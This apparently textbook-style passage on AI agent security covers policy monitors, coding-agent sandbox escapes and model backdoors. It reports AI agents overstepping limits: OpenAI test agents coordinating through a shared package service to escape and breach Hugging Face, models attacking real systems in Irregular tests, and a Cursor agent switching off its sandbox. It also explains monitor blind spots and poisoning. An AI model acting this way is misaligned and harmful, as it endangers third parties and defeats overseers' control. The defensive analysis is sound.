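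A tool gateway has more information to check, since it receives a named request to send mail, with a recipient and a text. But if the agent can also write and run a script that opens its own connection, mail sent that way bypasses the gateway.

The gap is especially wide for agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out that a click at a given position might open an email or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. When they stopped an agent from opening a website directly, it reached the site by searching for it and clicking the result.

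### Enforcing policies on web requests

ceLLMate is a browser extension that checks the requests the browser sends to websites instead of the agent's clicks. To place an order on Amazon, for example, the browser has to send a particular kind of request to a particular address, whichever way the agent reached the button. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a list that matches such requests to named actions, for example "PlaceOrder". They or another trusted party also write policies about these actions, such as allowing an order only if the total is at most $50.

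Before the agent starts, a language model selects the policies that fit the user's task, and the user confirms them. The model reads only the user's request and the list of policies, so a malicious web page cannot influence it. In tests, three leading models chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category. Some errors gave the agent more permissions than it needed, so the model is in the TCB unless the user reliably notices such mistakes.

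An agent limited to $50 per order could place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests. Enforcing the $50 limit on Amazon requires the order total, which appears on the page but not in the request, so the extension has to read it from the page and make sure it is up to date.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on GitLab with policies that allowed the agent only to read and write problem reports. They wrote scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent, so the test did not depend on a prompt injection succeeding. The scripts pursued 12 different goals, such as deleting a project or stealing an access key, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but every goal required an action that the policies prohibited.

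ceLLMate can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. An agent allowed to comment on a public report, for example, can paste a confidential document into the comment. Web requests carry more meaning than clicks, but a policy about them can't express "do not send this document" without examining the content. ceLLMate also doesn't interpret messages sent over WebSockets, the long-lived connections that many sites use for live updates.

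The TCB for ceLLMate's policies includes the browser, any other extension that can alter requests, and the developers who write the sitemap. If the developers leave an action out of the sitemap, ceLLMate adds no protection for it.

### Holding effects until a monitor releases them

KAIROS puts its monitor at the edge of the virtual machine, where tool calls and scripts produce the same kinds of file operations and web requests, so neither can avoid the check. The disadvantage is that policies can refer only to file paths, destinations and the values being sent, not to tool names.

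The monitor partly makes up for this by recording which values the agent received from trusted sources and which from sensitive ones. It refuses any file change or request that an explicit rule forbids. It allows any other whose important values, such as the recipient, came from a trusted source and whose destination is cleared for any sensitive data included. It holds the rest until the oracle, usually a language model, approves or rejects them.

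Holding an action gives the oracle time to gather evidence. The monitor applies a held file change to a copy that only the agent uses. It can also delay an outgoing request and give the agent a temporary reply so that the agent can keep working. The monitor can't hold requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the real answer, so the oracle decides on them immediately.

Hempel and colleagues give the example of an online guide that tells a coding agent to install a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. KAIROS holds the change while the agent carries on. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The monitor blocks the request, and the oracle then discards the hook. If the hook had done nothing until the following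 week, the oracle would have had to judge it without this evidence.

With KAIROS, the company could mark the harbour contract as sensitive, and the monitor would then look for its text in everything the agent sends. This comes closer to enforcing "do not send this document", but the match fails if the agent translates or encodes the text. The monitor would then release the message if the destination came from a trusted source. Hempel and colleagues therefore do not claim that KAIROS can stop an agent that deliberately disguises data.

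The monitor adds about two milliseconds to each file operation and one to each request, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. It can have a larger effect on how many tasks the agent completes. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks with the monitor and 55.5% without a defence, mainly because later steps depended on something the monitor was holding. An attacker that rewrote its injections after each failure succeeded 8.8% of the time with the monitor and 52.4% without a defence.

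However, these benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine for the monitor to guard. Hempel and colleagues connected it to named tool calls instead. The results therefore measure how well the policy and the oracle decide when the semantic gap is small, and performance may be worse on raw file operations and requests.

### Trusted software outside the sandbox

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven weaknesses that the security company Pillar found in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox itself, by writing something that a trusted component outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

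This is possible because a project folder contains settings that determine which programs the developer's other software runs. That software usually has all of the developer's permissions.

| Product | Trusted component | What it accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antigravity | The sandbox's rules | Any operating-system feature that the rules did not block |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Requests from the sandboxed agent |
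| Cursor | An extension for the Python language | The copy of Python in the project folder |
| Cursor | An extension for Git | Git settings that the sandbox had not recognised as such |
| Codex | A list of safe commands | A Git command's name, whatever its arguments |
| Cursor | The program that runs hooks | Hook settings in the project folder |
| Antigravity | The editor's task runner | Task settings in the project folder |

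Pillar lists fixes for all the findings except the two in Antigravity. Google accepted both as valid but lowered their severity because they were difficult to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them. An attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a malicious project, or hide instructions in one the developer already uses.

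That is a weak reason for leaving such a flaw open, since developers routinely work on other people's projects. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Microsoft gave a similar reason when they declined reports about browsers built into their coding tools. Both pointed to the prompt that asks whether the developer trusts the project. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, which reported the flaws, replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it.

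In the same research, Cursor's sandbox blocked a command, and the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the malicious page had no instruction to do so. A sandbox that the agent inside can switch off does not meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

By default, Codex cannot write to the folders that hold its own settings and Git's hooks. But OpenAI acknowledges that Codex can still alter other software installed in the project, which the developer's editor may later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training to prevent this. So if the policy is that no agent-written code runs outside the sandbox, the model is in the TCB.

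TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, recommends a scale for comparing sandboxes. A restriction scores low if a program can ignore it, and higher if the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in place. Such a scale would help buyers avoid a sandbox like Cursor's. It would not have exposed most of Pillar's findings, because even a perfectly enforced limit on where an agent can write does not control what other software does with the files the agent writes.

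### Allowed commands and destinations

Data can also leave through an action that the policy allows. The Claude Code leak used "ping", a command that tests whether another computer responds and that didn't need approval. Ping first looks up the other computer's name on the internet, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how this lookup could carry secrets to an attacker's server. The lookup system passed on whatever name it received, and the approval list treated ping as harmless because of its main purpose. Codex's list of safe commands had a similar weakness. A rule based on a command's name can't account for everything the command does with different arguments.

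Network filters can make the same mistake about destinations. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company AIR found in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. The filter correctly limited the agent to approved servers, but an approved server could contact an unapproved one while processing a digital certificate from the agent, and pass data to it. Vercel had no fix when the report appeared in October 2026, and AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw.

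Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, had a weakness in a different trusted component, the proxy on the host that keeps the agents' passwords and keys and adds them to approved requests. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that after a change to a third-party add-on, the proxy could send those keys to destinations the developer had not approved. The flaw affected connections to 13 services, and Docker fixed it in November 2026. Keeping the keys out of the virtual machine was sensible, but it made their secrecy depend on the proxy.

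### Deciding what to include

Pillar's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, argues in a commentary for SC Media that the security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. His company sells a product for monitoring such systems, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but OpenAI's account of its own sandbox supports it. The other cases show that the boundary also has to include the systems an agent can reach, such as Docker's background service, Vercel's approved servers and the package service in the Hugging Face incident.

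The worst-behaviour test still determines which of these systems are in the TCB, assuming the agent sends each one the most harmful input it can. An editor that only displays a file is outside the TCB, while one that runs programs from the project folder is inside it. Cohen and colleagues recommend running such helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, and requiring approval when an agent changes a setting that can start a program. Approval is the weaker measure if developers agree to every request.

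Suppose the mail assistant opens attachments in a virtual machine and saves converted copies to the company's document store. A program outside the virtual machine reads each copy to make it searchable. If a malicious file can take over that program, an attacker gains access to the internal documents even though the virtual machine works as intended. The company can run the program in its own sandbox, or let the assistant save only plain text, which gives an attacker far fewer ways to exploit the program.

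## Single points of trust and independent safeguards

The mail assistant's gateway, approval step and sandbox all guard against leaks. If one administrator account can change the settings of all three, anyone who steals its password can switch them all off. That account is a single point of trust, meaning a component or party whose failure alone defeats several safeguards.

A single point of failure, by contrast, concerns availability. It is a component that stops the whole service when it stops working. The usual remedy is a spare, which can make security worse. Suppose a gateway has a 1% chance of being down and a 1% chance of being controlled by an attacker. Adding a second gateway that can also send mail cuts the chance of an outage to 0.01%, but raises the chance that an attacker controls at least one gateway to almost 2%. If both gateways must pass every message, the chance of an outage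 is almost 2%, and the chance that an attacker controls both is 0.01%. With three gateways, any two of which must agree, the chance of an outage and the chance that an attacker controls enough gateways to send mail are each about 0.03%. These figures assume that the gateways fail independently, which would not be true of three copies of the same program with the same administrator password.

### Why counting safeguards misleads

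Suppose two safeguards each fail 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time. Now suppose that both also rely on a shared component, such as a login system, and that a fault in this component defeats both of them 2% of the time. The chance that both fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.02245,

or about 2.2%, which is nine times higher. Adding a third safeguard that relies on the same component only reduces this to 2.0%, and no number of further safeguards can bring it below 2%. Halving the failure rate of the shared component would reduce it to about 1.2%.

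Testing two safeguards separately does not reveal that they depend on a shared component. If each safeguard fails 5% of the time, and two of those five percentage points come from the shared component, both fail together about 2.1% of the time. An engineer who tests either one alone measures only the 5%. The dependency is visible only in cases where the first safeguard has failed. The second fails in about 42% of those cases, instead of 5%.

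These figures are also based on the assumption that the shared fault occurs by chance, whereas an attacker looks for it. An analyst can find it first by applying the worst-behaviour test and also listing which safeguards each component could defeat. A component that could defeat several safeguards is a single point of trust.

### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Most of the weaknesses that made this possible involved one shared component, JFrog's package service Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network connection separately. Many agents had no direct internet access, so they got software packages through Artifactory, which fetched them from outside, stored copies and passed them to the agents. By design, many runs used the same Artifactory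 credential.

This let Artifactory reach the internet and store material that agents sent to it, neither of which the sandboxes could do. An agent that could steer Artifactory's requests could therefore reach the internet through it, and agents in separate sandboxes could leave each other messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the incident, notes that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. The agents set up their first message board using the credential they already had, without needing a security flaw.

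Agents often turned to Artifactory when they couldn't complete a task in the intended way. The break-in came out of a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | One left a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file, and others began leaving notes too | Nothing reported |
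| 26 May | They reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Responders investigated an alert and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable | Responders found the break-in, rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaw and removed the shared credential from new runs |
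| 7–8 July | They reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 10 July | They found Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and shared them | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing reported |
| 19–20 July | They regained administrator rights over Artifactory and took over the machine beneath it | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in |

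OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and published its full report on 26 August, the same day as METR.

On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it, so the second safeguard worked after the first had failed. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which needed outside access to function. Both of OpenAI's layers of protection had an opening for this service.

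The message board also removed the protection of running agents separately. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each run has a 1% chance of making each one. A single run makes all three one time in a million, so 1,200 isolated runs have about a 0.12% chance of producing a success. If the runs can share what they find, each discovery has to happen only once, and success is almost certain. The effect in the real attack was similar, though the discoveries were less regular. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It judged that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

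### Missed warnings and late detection

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the break-in. In May a team noticed the messages and the internet access. On 27 June responders found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over Artifactory, but incident response leaders did not understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The third warning came to light only because Artifactory had stopped working, which is how OpenAI discovered that its package service was a single point of trust.

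The repair of 5 and 6 July dealt with one flaw and one credential but left Artifactory connected to the internet and shared between runs. The agents found another flaw within days. According to METR, they could also write messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for JFrog's later update list eight vulnerabilities, so fixing them one at a time was unlikely to be enough.

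Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI's monitoring, stopped the attack on the company. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, using detection and controls that did not depend on OpenAI's systems. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came six days later.

By 19 July the monitoring was at risk. About two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not describe any tampering with the tool, but with a few more hours the agents might have been able to attack it.

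METR's review confirms the scale of the coordination, but it covers much less than OpenAI's report. Almost all the records METR studied date from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings and the later response depends on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI also supplied the data and could redact the text, though METR states that the review mentions every important redaction. METR had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and says it cannot rule out deliberate deception by that model. Using another company's model would have made the analysis more independent, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential records with that company.

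### The redesign

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. The new design is also meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. These changes address the architecture, unlike the repair in early July.

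High-risk runs may still use a service that provides cached internet content when their work requires it. On 26 May agents used a similar service, WebCache, to write to Hugging Face and to set up a relay to the wider internet. The redesign is therefore safer only if the remaining service has much tighter limits than the old ones on what it can fetch and what agents can store or send through it. The Cloud Security Alliance traces the whole escalation to one piece of shared infrastructure with broader access than it needed, and a replacement can end up with the same excess access if researchers keep asking for exceptions.

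The same pattern can arise in an ordinary company. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, observes that email, Slack or shared documents could play the same role for people's personal agents as the package cache, giving a worm what it needs to spread. Even if each employee's mail assistant runs in its own sandbox, the assistants can all read the same document store. A hostile email could make one assistant save instructions there, where the others would find them when searching.

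### One testing firm, four AI companies

A company can also be a single point of trust. Irregular is an Israeli start-up that tests AI models before release. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts its staff at roughly 45. During its tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the partner in all three incidents it describes. In each, a Claude model had the task of breaking into a fictional company's network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test by the same partner.

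The other companies' cases followed the same pattern. OpenAI's case, which was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, involved a real website with the same name as Irregular's fictional target. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 made unauthorised changes to another company's infrastructure, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during an Irregular test.

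Several safeguards depended on the belief that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in its products. It describes this practice as safe only if the test is properly contained. Neither company checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs in real time. The false statement in the prompt also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

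That last point explains less than Anthropic first thought. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and Anthropic's later assessment found that the model was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the model's caution was a weak safeguard even apart from the false prompt.

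Irregular told The Record that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later said the same of Google's. Anthropic's three original incidents came from three different fictional scenarios, so the fault must have been in something they shared. If the same fault also caused the January incident, it went unnoticed for about six months. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the company fixed the fault the day it was discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

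Sharing a testing firm had the advantage that one client's discovery could help the others. Anthropic found the problem by searching 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and it told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular could then warn its other clients, and Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta learned of its case this way. Using four separate firms would have exposed fewer AI companies to a single mistake, but it would also have limited this benefit.

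That benefit depends on Irregular passing on everything it knows. Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that contracts address this. If a testing firm later discovers a fault in its set-up, it should be able to tell each customer which of that customer's past tests were run with the fault present. This would require the firm to keep some records, and it would make a fault easier to trace, though not less likely.

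### What independence costs

The most direct way to reduce the risk from a shared package service is separation of privilege. OpenAI could have divided the work between two services. One would fetch packages from the internet and have no contact with agents. The other would have no internet connection and would give agents read-only copies. An agent that took over the second service would still be unable to reach the internet, and agents could not leave messages on it as long as it remained read-only. This design is slower and less convenient because someone has to choose and copy the packages in advance, and tasks that need live web pages cannot run.

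An AI company and its testing firm could likewise each block internet access at a point the other does not control. Either block alone would have prevented the Irregular incidents. But the AI company would need some control over the tester's network, which could weaken the tester's independence when its results are unwelcome. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Cutting off access makes the tests safer but less realistic.

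Separate credentials require fewer resources. If each run has its own short-lived credential, responders can see which run did what and can cancel one credential without stopping every run. In the July incident, this would have made tracing easier, but it would not have closed the message board, because the runs would still have shared the service. Separate credentials can also depend on one key. On 13 July, agents stole the key Artifactory used to sign its administrator credentials and could then forge new ones at will. A company therefore has to protect the signing key separately, and should keep the credentials for its monitoring tools where the monitored systems cannot reach them.

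Diverse components help when an attacker has to defeat all of them. Two network filters from different makers are less likely to share a flaw than two copies of one filter. But a company has to buy, configure and update both, and it gains little if the same administrator account controls them. If either filter can let traffic through by itself, adding a different one only gives the attacker a second set of flaws to try.

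Using monitors that rely on different evidence matters more than using monitors from different makers. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked it. OpenAI now relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitors and reports that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible because those agents wrote openly about cheating, but such monitors are weak when a model's own reasoning has led it to a false belief. A network alarm that reports any contact with an outside address would not depend on the model's reasoning.

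The last remedy is a stop mechanism that works even if the agents control the systems they run on. A person also has to use it, and on 27 June the responders chose not to. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

False alarms are the main drawback. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, many of which ran for days. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 10,000, a test with 30,000 runs produces about three false alarms. Stopping only the flagged runs would waste little computing, but it would not reliably stop a group of agents that share a message board. Stopping the whole test would be safer but could waste days of computing each time.

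A stricter design lets runs continue only while a separate monitor keeps renewing their permission, so an agent that disables the monitor ends its own run. The monitor becomes a single point of failure, since any fault in it halts all the work. That is acceptable for a dangerous test, where a lost day does much less harm than a break-in. For the mail assistant, the company might require the monitor's permission only for messages that contain internal documents and let other replies go out while the monitor is down.

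## Trusting the origin of weights, training data and code

The company wrote few of the programs that make up the gateway, sandbox and monitors around the mail assistant. Its engineers can check a program's source code for flaws, but the computer runs a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source, and the binary can contain a flaw that the source does not. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a compiler can introduce such a flaw even when the compiler's own source code also looks clean.

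### Thompson's compiler

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version of the compiler compiles the next. Information can therefore pass from binary to binary without appearing in the source. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer wants the C compiler to accept a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab character. The programmer writes the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace 11 with \v in the source, because the installed compiler translates \v to 11. After that change, the number is only in the binary, and every later version compiled from it inherits the number.

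Thompson used the same effect to hide a backdoor, a secret function that only someone who knows about it can use:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password he knows.
2. He added code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new binary. This works because a program can be written to output its own text, along with any other text attached to it.
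3. He compiled this source, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source.

Anyone who later compiles the clean compiler source with that binary gets another compiler with both additions, and it will add the password to every login program it compiles.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The compiler is in the TCB of every program it compiles, and so is the older compiler that compiled it. He noted that the same trick would work in other programs that process code, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect. He credited the idea to a US Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system.

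Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack internally, according to thaliaarchi's page of personal notes, *Trusting Trust*. A colleague noticed it because a mistake made the compiler's binary grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

A more systematic check is diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler described in a PhD dissertation. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, it should produce a binary identical to the second one when it compiles its own source. The engineer still has to trust that the two compilers do not contain the same backdoor.

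### How far the argument applies to models

A model's weights resemble a compiled binary because a training process produces them from code, data and random numbers, and nobody can read them like source code. A model is harder to check than a compiler in some respects. A compiler's source code specifies what the compiler should do, but even complete, untampered training data does not specify how a model will respond to a particular email. Recompiling a compiler also costs little, whereas retraining a large model is very expensive and rarely produces exactly the same weights.

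Thompson's argument is weaker for AI models in one respect. His backdoor copies itself into every new version of the compiler, but a backdoor in one model does not automatically carry over to the next model if the developer trains it from scratch. It might carry over if the developer starts from the old weights or uses the old model to write training data or code.

A company that uses somebody else's model faces three risks. The model file may run code on the company's machine, an outsider may have tampered with the training data to change how the model behaves, and the supplier may have built in a backdoor that testing cannot find.

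### Model files that run code

Suppose the company downloads a small open model to sort incoming mail on its own server. Many such models come as pickle files, which use Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file can rebuild almost any object because it is a short program that Python runs when it loads the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain that this program can import and call nearly any Python function. This lets a file reconstruct a complicated model, but it also lets a malicious file run operating-system commands. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a file that deletes everything on the developer's machine when it loads.

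Anyone who can alter the file is therefore in the TCB for everything the loading program can reach, even if nobody queries the model. Safer formats, such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, remove this risk by storing the weights as data, with no instructions to execute. The program that reads the file must still work correctly, but its job is much simpler, and independent auditors have examined the format. A safe format does not affect what the weights make the model do.

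Pickle has become less common in new models. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3%), but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Older pickle models remain in use, and the most popular file in the newer study, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

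Users who need a pickle file can load it with a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main library for building models, now does this by default. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 sampled repositories that offered only pickle files had at least one model the loader would reject. Some libraries switch the loader off so their models will work. PickleBall, the researchers' own system, instead works out from a library's source code which functions its models need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

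Scanners examine a file before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. PickleScan and two other scanners could not analyse files packaged in one way that PyTorch accepts. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and judges each function by how the file uses it. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. These results are much better, but the researchers assembled the test themselves, and it gives little evidence of how DITTO would perform against attackers who adapt to it. A scanner that decides which files are safe to load is also part of the TCB.

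### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can poison this data by adding documents that teach the model to behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the change.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally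 more text. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each of these documents contained the start of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attacker had needed the same percentage for every model, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400 documents.

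In two other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

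These results undermine the hope that a large quantity of clean data will protect a model, but they do not establish that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones, such as misusing an agent's tools, need more examples. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters.

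A poisoned model would be dangerous in the mail assistant because a stranger can email it the trigger. The gateway would still use its record of what the model has read to prevent an unapproved release, but the model could falsify a summary.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A supplier that trains the model itself has far more control than someone who can only add documents. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another firm to train a model for approving loans. The model h takes an application x and answers +1 or −1. A dishonest supplier delivers a different model, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, for which

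h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The supplier could then sell rejected applicants the small change that gets their loans approved. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model h̃ from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

One of the paper's two main theorems is that, if one-way functions exist, any training procedure for a classifier can have a backdoor that a tester cannot detect just by sending inputs to the model and reading its answers. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and almost all cryptography also requires them.

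The proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The supplier adds a signature checker to the model. To activate the backdoor, the supplier alters unimportant details of the application so that they form a valid signature on the rest, and the checker then overrides the model's answer. Without the secret key, finding even one input that triggers the checker is infeasible. Someone who can inspect the weights might still notice the checker.

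The other theorem covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems. This theorem applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

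Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies each entry of the input by a random number and adds up the results. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while the gᵢ and bᵢ keep their random starting values. The supplier follows the correct training procedure on the correct data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the cosines' signs and reverses the model's answer.

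This backdoor is the closest parallel to Thompson's compiler, since neither the training program nor the data shows any flaw. A customer could demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the right program on the right data, and still receive the backdoor. To prevent this, the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or several parties could generate them jointly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this helps only a customer who knows what program to run, not one who is paying for the supplier's expertise.

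### Replies to the 2022 result

The theorem about full access to the weights covers only networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than modern language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the backdoor in random Fourier features is weak, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the supplier's. The supplier's secret therefore gives little special power, even though it remains safe.

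Bogdanov and colleagues build a stronger backdoor for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The supplier can then efficiently find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, but nobody else can. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing whether a model has this backdoor.

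*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the kinds of image classifiers people use in practice. The attack hides a faint pattern in the weights and covers it with random noise. On one standard image set, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the clean one, so it does not cover a tester who has the original weights. The attack also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a customer who knew the original accuracy might notice.

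For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) hides the backdoor with program obfuscation, which makes code unreadable without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this method far from practical, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated code.

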